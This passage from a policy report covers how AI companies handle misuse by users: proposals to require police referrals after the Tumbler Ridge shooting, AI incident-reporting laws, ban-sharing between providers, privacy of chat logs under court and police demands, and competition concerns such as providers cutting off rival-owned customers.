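Canadian ministers wanted OpenAI to do more. After a meeting two days before the letter, Solomon said he was disappointed that OpenAI had offered "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In March he asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to go back over every message the company had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026).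 Altman told him that reassessments were under way, The Logic reported. Solomon also said that Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts would help review high-risk cases involving Canadian users, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*.

Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already called for a national threshold for reports by AI companies, and in September the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

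The Logic reported that the Canadian government asked its expert panel on online harms whether to make AI companies report imminent threats of violence. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, would not require that, but the text published by the Parliament of Canada would require chatbot companies to do two things relevant to a case like this one.

- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The same applies to suicide and self-harm.
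- The company must tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police. It must also report how many times it did so, which forces it notified and in what circumstances.

A company with no criteria for contacting the police could comply by telling the regulator that it has none. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* also distinguishes publishing a policy from having a duty to act. Later regulations could go further, because the bill allows them to add measures for users who express an intention to kill or injure someone.

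Even the crisis rule might not have applied in Tumbler Ridge, because writing violent scenes as fiction does not clearly express an intention. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported on 5 December that the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

### Whether the law should require a report

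Each AI company currently sets its own policy on when to call the police. A legal duty to report would give all of them the same threshold. It would also help an employee who wants to report but faces a reluctant manager, as British Columbia alleges happened at OpenAI. Companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet, because a referral reveals to customers that staff read some conversations. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief to ministers, cited OpenAI's silence as a reason to regulate chatbots immediately.

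The main difficulty is deciding how much suspicion should trigger a report. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Suppose, for example, that a country has 10 million chatbot users, ten of whom are planning an attack. The provider refers eight of the ten to the police, along with one in every 10,000 other users. The police receive about 1,008 reports, and more than 99% concern people who were not planning an attack. Even if the provider wrongly refers only a tenth as many people, 100 of its 108 reports will be wrong.

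A wrong report can do serious harm. OpenAI says it avoids referring too many cases partly because a police visit to someone's home can be distressing. The person reported may be a novelist, or a teenager with intrusive thoughts who had told nobody else. People who expect to be reported may stop talking about violent thoughts. Many US states require therapists to warn of dangerous patients. The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), estimated that mandatory duties of this kind raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients kept quiet or therapists avoided risky patients. One study of therapists can't establish what a duty to report would do if applied to chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that such a duty saves lives.

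Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in the Epoch Times that even the current bill will lead companies to report too much, because its duties are vague and its fines are large. The law firm Torys puts the maximum fine at 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater (*Bill C-34*, 2026). Neilson expects companies to send false positives to the police to be safe, which could give police private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, would rather start with a transparency law than extend online harms rules to private chats.

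A narrow duty to report would meet most of these objections. It would apply only after a trained reviewer had read the conversation and concluded that the user posed a credible risk of killing or seriously injuring someone. It would protect companies that report in good faith or reasonably decide not to. Companies would face penalties for a poor process, such as understaffed review or a failure to stop banned users from returning, but not for every attack a reviewer failed to foresee. The June 2025 account might still have gone unreported, depending on what the conversations contained.

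### What bank reports show about over-reporting

Banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. It normally has 30 days to file. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it from telling the customer about it.

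The Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, dismissing about 96% of the alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

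The 4% figure understates how useful the reports are. Investigators can search them in a database without contacting the bank, and a report may matter only years later, when the same name appears in another case. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. This is the share of people who used any reports, not the share of reports used, so investigators can value the reports even though most of the huge number produced have no visible result.

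They also support the worry about defensive reporting, as does the jump in reports after the Bank of Boston's penalty. The economist Előd Takáts explained how this happens in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If the fine for missing a criminal is very large and an unnecessary report costs the bank almost nothing, the bank reports nearly everyone, and the government can no longer use the reports to decide whom to investigate. Takáts proposed lower fines and a small fee for each report.

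AI companies would face the same incentives, but the consequences would be worse. A mistaken bank report usually sits in a database, and the customer may never notice it. But a warning of imminent violence is useful only if an officer acts on it within hours or days, and police could not visit 4.6 million people a year. Banking is a better model for suspected fraud, where reports can wait until several point to the same person.

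### What AI laws require companies to report

The laws written for frontier models mostly concern disasters. California's SB 53, for example, has since January 2026 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

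That 24-hour rule would not cover a user planning a shooting, because such a plan does not meet the definition of an incident. The definition covers theft of a model's parameters, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model, if the result is death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event, and the model must have played a particular part, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge attack would fall far short of this. Anthropic's discovery of the rocket builders in Yemen and of the chikungunya grant application would too, since neither had led to harm on that scale.

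New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has also inspired a framework in Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that companies give the government enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how it will sort through the reports.

The European Union sets a lower bar for harm. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A single death counts if an AI system led to it, even indirectly. The code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. A provider might therefore have to report an attack like the one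 in Tumbler Ridge, but only after people had died.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to a duty to warn. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of something that suggests a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports under the act. How far the duty applies to private chatbot conversations depends on whether the service counts as hosting them.

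In the US Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model's dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, as part of a wider plan, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents and let state attorneys general request the reports, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Its sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it, and the new version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer (December 2026), in "The strongest AI bills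 yet".

| Law or proposal | Status | What the company reports | Deadline | Does it cover misuse by a user? | Does it require KYC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only if it causes a catastrophe | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Much as in California | No |
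| AI Act and code of practice, EU | In force | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | Only after serious harm | No; the code lists access for vetted users as a possible safeguard |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, US House | Introduced | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches, safety incidents | 7 days | The Commerce Department would set the thresholds | Not among the duties PYMNTS describes |
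| FRONTIER Act, US House | Introduced and revised | Safety incidents | Not given in Restrepo's summary | No separate duty in Restrepo's summary | Not among the duties Restrepo describes |
| Bill C-34, Canada | In committee | Criteria for notifying police, and the number of notifications | Set by later regulations | Yes, but only by disclosing what the company did | No |

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a KYC requirement. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a frontier model. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left the requirement out. A government that wants to hear about dangerous customers before they cause harm would need a separate rule that doesn't depend on a safety incident happening first.

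### Sharing technical warnings

Someone banned by one provider for misuse can open an account with another the same day. Similarly, the operator of the biology platform behind the chikungunya application began sending sensitive questions to other companies' models. Companies can make such switching harder by warning one another.

Companies find it easiest to share technical indicators, such as the web domains, malware files and network addresses that an attacker uses. These reveal little about ordinary users, and a mistake usually wastes only some of an analyst's time. But they go out of date quickly, since an attacker can rent a new server within minutes. A description of the attacker's method stays useful longer. For example, when Anthropic explains how a reseller spreads requests across thousands of accounts, other providers can look for the same pattern even after the reseller has replaced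 every account.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives companies a regular channel for sharing warnings. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A vulnerability might be a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards. The members decide what to share, so the agreement works only as long as each thinks helping its competitors is worthwhile. Competition law also limits what they can discuss.

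Legal protection makes companies more willing to share warnings. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from lawsuits when they shared signs of cyberattacks, if they first removed irrelevant personal information. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025 before extending it. Banks have a broader arrangement. Those that register with the Treasury may tell one another about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism.

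### Sharing the names of banned users

Companies take a bigger risk when they share names. In July 2026, claims circulated that AI companies keep a shared list of banned users. OpenAI's descriptions of its enforcement, from February and April, cover only its own accounts. It says it tries to ban a user's other ChatGPT accounts and stop new ones, but doesn't mention sharing names with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 announcement describes an exchange of technical information, not a register of people. Without a primary source for the claim, someone designing a monitoring regime should assume that a ban at one company does not apply at another.

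A shared list would also spread mistakes. Suppose a provider bans 955 accounts, about 100 of them wrongly, and four other providers copy the bans automatically. The wrongly banned users lose access to all five services, and a successful appeal to the first provider restores their access to the other four only if those providers also reverse their bans. A determined misuser can still evade the list by registering with a new email address. Matching verified identity documents would catch more of these people, but every company using the list would then hold sensitive data about people it had never served.

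Child protection offers a better model. In the Lantern programme, run by an industry group, the Tech Coalition, companies share signals such as the email addresses and usernames of accounts that broke their rules against child sexual exploitation. A company that finds a match has to review its own evidence before acting, because a match alone doesn't prove anything. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts.

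AI companies could share warnings about the most serious cases in the same way, such as a user who repeatedly sought help with a biological weapon. Each warning would include the evidence and the company's level of confidence, and would expire unless the company renewed it. If the company reversed its ban, it would have to withdraw the warning everywhere. This would be slower than a shared list and would miss people who had changed their details, but one company's error would not automatically shut someone out of every major model.

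## Protecting users' privacy

Police referrals, shared warnings and threat reports all depend on companies keeping what users type. Most of those users have done nothing wrong. Their chats can be unusually revealing, linking them to a verified name makes the record more dangerous to the user, and people outside the company can also obtain it.

### What a chat history reveals

OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to handle "some of the most personal parts of their lives". Smith reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (2025) that contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots saw users' real names and other private details.

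Users give chatbots personal details because they get better answers. Someone who would type only a drug's name into a search engine may tell a chatbot about their diagnosis, the other medicines they take and why their employer mustn't find out. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that a model becomes more useful as it remembers more, but the company then holds a fuller log of the user's life.

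Removing names from such records gives users only limited privacy. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. If the provider has checked a user's passport, no one has to infer that user's identity from the records.

### What courts can order

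In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company over copyright, wanted the logs as evidence. The order covered consumer accounts and most API customers, but not enterprise accounts or customers with zero data retention. A deleted chat about a divorce, for example, disappeared from the user's screen but stayed on OpenAI's servers. Many people rely on deletion; OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026).

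The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September. OpenAI could resume deleting most new chats. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

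National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers also asked for a sample of 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. The court ordered it to produce all 20 million, because even unrelated chats could help decide whether OpenAI had made fair use of the articles. It weighed users' privacy and found it sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the chats. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

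Chats with a known author can become public too. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered most of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats to be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons, and noted that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The case for releasing these chats is strong, because the public can't otherwise judge whether OpenAI should have called the police. But users who don't know about a lawsuit can't argue for their own privacy. In both lawsuits OpenAI argued for users' privacy, and it also had its own reasons to keep the chats from its opponents.

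Chats also turn up in smaller cases. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Washington Post review that found them cited in 12 court cases. The law doesn't give chats with a chatbot the same confidentiality as conversations with a lawyer or doctor, though users may treat it like one.

### What police ask for

Government requests to OpenAI rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026.

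| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content and one of the ten emergency requests. Even the latest total is less than one request per million users. The table leaves out US national-security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to publish only as a range (0 to 249 for that half-year). It also leaves out civil lawsuits, and the publishers' lawsuit alone covered far more chats than all the requests in the table.

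*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that the first known federal warrant for an OpenAI user's data came from an investigation into websites that shared child abuse material. The investigators knew about certain prompts and wanted to find out who had typed them. That is a good use of a warrant, but police could use the same method to identify everyone who typed a particular question, such as one about abortion pills or the route of a protest. Most of those people would have committed no crime.

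Pfefferkorn compares this to geofence warrants, which require a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene. After Google began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants it received.

### Thieves, insiders and future governments

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attacker had compromised a firm that handled its customer support. The attacker may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the firm had used to review appeals about users' ages. Users who want their accounts back have little choice but to send a document. AI companies create the same risk when they ask for identity documents during an appeal, as Anthropic does with some flagged accounts.

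Using a specialist firm doesn't remove the risk. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies such as TikTok and Uber, had left an administrator's login details exposed for more than a year.

Employees with access to user data can misuse it. US prosecutors said that in 2015 a Twitter engineer working for Saudi Arabia looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. An AI company's records would be at least as useful as Twitter's to a government looking for its critics.

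A company also can't promise what a future government will do. The 1940 census collected much less about people than a chat log would reveal, and Americans answered it under a legal guarantee of confidentiality. Congress lifted the guarantee in 1942, and the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that the Census Bureau then gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C.

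### People who feel watched ask less

Monitoring can affect people even if nobody misuses the data. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Views had been rising before the revelations, but they dropped immediately afterward and then kept declining. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Americans also searched Google less for terms that might get them into trouble with the government. Reading about such subjects is legal, and students and journalists have good reasons to do it.

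Neither study could rule out every other cause, since the news also affects what people look up. A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues had better controls. They asked 239 people to talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen. People who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than people who believed a human controlled it.

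This suggests that some users will hold back if they know that staff may read their chats. The most affected are likely to be people who ask a chatbot because they can't ask anyone they know. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI monitoring. ChatGPT has grown to more than a billion users, so worries about privacy haven't driven most people away, but users may still avoid asking about some things.

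### The case for monitoring anyway

Supporters of monitoring reply that it protects victims, whose privacy and safety matter too. This is clearly true for child abuse images. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from comparing a digital fingerprint of each file with the fingerprints of known abuse images. An ordinary family photograph will almost never match, so innocent users lose very little privacy.

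The argument is weaker when the provider is looking for something vaguer. Nobody has a list of fingerprints for plans to hurt someone, so a classifier has to interpret everyone's words and will misread some of them. These mistakes can affect many people. According to its enforcement figures, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Of 398,000 appeals, 42,000 succeeded (about 11%, up from about 3%). In at least some of the successful appeals, staff had probably read the chats of someone who had done nothing wrong.

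Supporters also say that providers already hold most of this data. This supports automated checks on text that the provider has to process anyway, but it does little to justify collecting identity documents or keeping chats for longer. A provider that keeps chats for two years alongside a passport number holds far more data about a user than one that keeps them for 30 days under an invented email address. Some people also never chose to give the provider their data, such as the customers of other labs whose requests were relayed to Claude.

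OpenAI has relied on consent in court, arguing that a user who sued it had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). This may be a good legal defence, but few people read such terms, and someone frightened about a symptom is unlikely to stop and read them.

### Legal limits in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to monitor misuse but requires them to justify the data they use. Under data minimisation, a company may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. If it needs to know that a user is an adult, it will struggle to justify storing a passport number. Purpose limitation stops it from using the data for something incompatible with the original purpose, such as using selfies from identity checks to target advertisements. The company must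 also delete personal data it no longer needs. The rules are stricter for face maps that identify people and for data about health, religion or political opinions, which ordinary chats often contain.

EU law restricts governments too. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store metadata about all their customers for at least six months. A law that made AI companies store everyone's chats would face a stronger objection, because it would cover content as well.

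US law depends more on who does the searching. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it binds only the government. A company can search its own service without a warrant unless it acts as "an instrument or agent of the Government", a test that the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet*. In a judgment published by FindLaw, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Google had acted privately when it scanned a user's files for child abuse images. A Google employee had already viewed the flagged files, so the police could look at them without violating the user's rights.

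Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to view files that no company employee has opened. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that they did. Two other appeals courts have taken a similar view and two the opposite one, according to Inside Privacy. The Ninth Circuit's rule also gives a company that wants the police to act quickly a reason to let its staff read the material first.

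Requiring AI companies to report what their reviewers find is legally safer than requiring them to search. US law requires online services to report child abuse material they find but doesn't require them to look for it. If a law made AI companies search every chat for signs of violence, a defendant could argue that they had become agents of the government, and a court might exclude the evidence. PPSA (2026), an advocacy group, argued in a Supreme Court brief that even the existing duty to report coerces companies. The Tenth Circuit (2016) ruled that NCMEC, which receives the reports, is a government body.

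The rules for police who demand a user's chats are less settled. Pfefferkorn argues that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant. But the judge in the Tumbler Ridge case found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. That dispute was about keeping court documents secret, so another court may decide differently in a criminal case.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court gave users some protection in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a technology company, even if the user agreed to share it. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the ruling casts doubt on an older doctrine that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. But the ruling did not cover chatbots, whose status the law firm Perkins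 Coie described in 2026 as an open question. Until courts settle it, much depends on company policy. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police the content of chats, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

A provider often needs only one fact about a user, such as whether they are over 18. An outside checker can examine the user's identity document and send the provider a yes or no, so the provider holds no document for a thief to steal. But the provider can't recognise a banned user who comes back, because the same answer applies to millions of people. The checker may still learn which services the user visits.

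A chatbot could use anonymous credentials to hide that from the checker too. David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s, and Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical version in 2001.

1. The user's phone creates a long random number, called the secret, and never reveals it.
2. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the user's passport once. It then signs a credential that combines the secret with facts such as "over 18". The phone sends the secret in a disguised form, so the issuer never sees it.
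3. When the user opens the chatbot, the phone proves to the provider that it holds a credential with a valid signature and the fact "over 18". This is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider without revealing the signature, the secret or any other fact.
4. The phone mixes new random numbers into every proof. Two proofs from one phone look as unrelated as proofs from two phones, so the provider can't use them to link Monday's session with Tuesday's, even with the issuer's help.

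If the provider could never link sessions, one person could open a thousand accounts. To prevent this, the phone can also calculate a code from the secret and the provider's name, and prove that it did so correctly. A user always has the same code at Anthropic and an unrelated one at OpenAI. Anthropic could allow one account per code and ban a code permanently without knowing whose it is, but it could then link everything that person did on its service. If the code also depended on the month, Anthropic could link sessions only within a month, but a banned user could return the next month.

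Patrick Tsang and colleagues found a way around this in 2007. In their method, the user proves that none of the banned sessions was theirs, and the provider learns nothing else. But the computation grows with the length of the ban list. If each comparison took a thousandth of a second, checking 11.4 million bans would take more than three hours at every login. A permanent code is therefore more realistic for a large provider.

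Anonymous credentials hinder investigators most in serious cases, because the provider has no verified name to give the police. The provider also can't check who owns a company or warn other providers about a particular person. Users can lend or sell their credentials, and a payment card or home network address may still reveal who they are. The method suits ordinary consumer accounts but not customers who want a model to write exploits, because the provider needs to be able to hold those customers responsible.

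### Keeping less data and separating it

A provider can store names and chats in separate systems and let staff connect them only for an approved investigation. OpenAI does something similar before it trains models on conversations, by filtering out identifying information and detaching the chats from users' accounts. With separate storage, a thief who steals only the chats has to work out who wrote them, though some will contain names. Investigators lose a little time but almost no evidence, so every large provider should store the two separately. Doing so doesn't protect users if a court orders the company to hand over both.

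Keeping only flagged chats removes far more data. At the 0.05% flag rate Anthropic measured for one of its systems, a provider would keep about one exchange in 2,000. But it would lose everything its classifiers missed, and could no longer search old chats for a newly discovered attack method. The chats it kept could still be very sensitive, and many would belong to innocent users.

Deleting data quickly is the best protection against demands from courts and police. Proton VPN, a service that hides customers' network addresses, has received 458 binding orders since 2017. It has disclosed no user information in response, because it doesn't keep the logs needed to identify anyone, CyberInsider reported. Google now leaves location histories on users' phones, so it has none to hand over when police serve it with a geofence warrant.

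A provider that deletes old chats can't investigate abuse that began before its oldest records. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary chats after 30 days and keep flagged ones for a longer, fixed period. OpenAI could still trace the account it had banned eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, which would have been difficult if it had deleted everything after 30 days. A company should also set its deletion schedule before a dispute begins. In July 2026 the news publishers asked the New York court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

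Secure hardware can protect chats while a provider checks them. A classifier runs in a sealed part of a chip that encrypts its memory and produces a signed record of the program it runs. Outsiders can use the record to confirm that the program sends out only alerts, if they trust the chip's maker and can inspect the program. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has a similar aim.

A sealed system makes false positives harder to correct, because human reviewers can't clear a harmless account if they aren't allowed to read anything. It therefore needs a way for them to open a flagged chat, for example with the user's consent during an appeal or with approval from a second member of staff.

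### Controlling who looks

Staff or contractors will still be able to read some chats. Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Whatever the court decides, a provider should be able to show who opened each chat, when and for which case. A separate team can compare a sample of these records with real investigations to look for misuse, such as someone reading an ex-partner's chats. This hardly weakens detection, because investigators only have to enter a case number.

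Users can challenge a disclosure only if they know about it. Anthropic tells users about government requests unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses data in civil cases, where this is legal and appropriate. These promises don't help a user if staff read their flagged chat and then clear it. The provider could notify users after it closes the case, because immediate notice could lead a criminal to switch to another service. US law already requires courts to notify the targets of most criminal wiretaps, normally within 90 days after the wiretap ends.

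An outside auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises. The security firm Securitum, for example, spent a week in May 2026 assessing the infrastructure behind Proton VPN's no-logs policy. For an AI company, an auditor could open test accounts, have conversations designed to trigger flags, delete them and search the company's systems for them after the deletion deadline. The auditor could also check that the access records show every member of staff who opened the test chats. The audit would take some of the company's money and staff time, but the auditor would not need to read any real user's conversations.

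## Preventing harm to competition

A provider's records can expose a customer's business as well as its users' private lives. Many providers sell products of their own, so they can use what they see to compete with customers, or refuse to serve a customer that a rival owns. Monitoring rules may also cost small providers more than they can afford, and companies that warn one another about dangerous customers may collectively exclude them.

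### A supplier that sees which products sell

Suppose a startup uses a provider's model to build a tool that drafts planning applications for architects. The provider sees the startup's use grow from 5 million tokens a month to 2 billion in six months. If it stores the requests, it can also read the instructions the startup spent months refining and see which features architects use most. It could then launch the same tool without paying for the failed experiments. Zero data retention would hide the instructions, but the provider would still see how fast the startup's use was growing.

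There is no well-documented case of a model provider copying a customer's product this way. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when several of its customers already sold coding tools, but anyone could see that such tools were popular. The nearest official finding comes from staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. Having the information doesn't prove that they used it to compete.

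The evidence from online marketplaces is stronger. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used independent sellers' data to develop Amazon's own products, although company policy forbade it. Amazon allowed staff to use combined figures for several sellers, but in one set of figures, for a car-boot organiser, a single small firm accounted for almost all the sales. The European Commission objected to Amazon's use of sellers' data, and in 2022 Amazon promised to stop using sellers' non-public data to compete with them. The Commission accepted the promise without ruling that Amazon had broken the law.

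A 2018 study by Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu found that, over ten months, Amazon started selling about 3% of the independent sellers' products in the sample, favouring popular, highly rated ones. Amazon could have found these from its public rankings, so the study doesn't show that it used private data. Shoppers benefited from cheaper delivery, but the small sellers affected seemed less willing to expand on Amazon. Startups that expect a model provider to copy them may be similarly reluctant to build on its model.

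OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train models on business customers' content by default. This stops a model from learning the startup's instructions, but it doesn't stop a product manager from looking at a chart of the fastest-growing customers. A better contract would forbid the provider from using any customer's non-public data, including usage totals, to plan a competing product. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes a similar rule on the largest platforms. Providers would still need usage totals to plan how many chips to buy, so the rule has to restrict how they use the data and who sees it.

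### Refusing to supply a rival

An ownership check meant to find a hostile state's front company can also reveal that a customer belongs to a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the access that Windsurf, a coding tool, had to Claude, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

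The shortage explains why Anthropic had to ration Claude but not why it chose to restrict Windsurf. According to The American Bazaar (2025), Windsurf had no direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, while competitors such as Cursor apparently did. Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude 4 with their own API keys. Windsurf lost its supply over OpenAI's planned purchase, which later fell through.

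Cursor had the same problem a year later, when SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, bought it. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, about two and a half months later, and would not provide its next model. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had broken them. Past violations are a better reason to refuse a customer than rivalry alone, though OpenAI also competes with SpaceX.

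Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. The market research firm IDC (2026) suggested this might be because Anthropic has access to SpaceX's computing power. If so, a rival with something to trade can keep its access to models where a small startup could not. Cursor was also well placed to cope without OpenAI's models, which it said handled only about 5% of its users' traffic.

US law generally lets a company choose its customers, and courts rarely force even a monopolist to supply a rival. EU rules have let cloud customers switch provider on two months' notice since September 2025, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that this doesn't protect customers whose provider drops them. No one has ruled on whether these rules cover access to a model through an API.

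Providers also restrict what customers may build. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including a competing model. Without some such limit, a rival could copy expensive research for the price of the requests. But each time the provider enters a new market, the restriction can cover more customers, including those who were in that market first. Switching providers may not help them, since OpenAI describes its own terms as similar to xAI's. A narrower term would ban training general-purpose models on the provider's model's answers but allow any product that was on sale before the provider's own version.

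### Compliance costs that small providers can't spread

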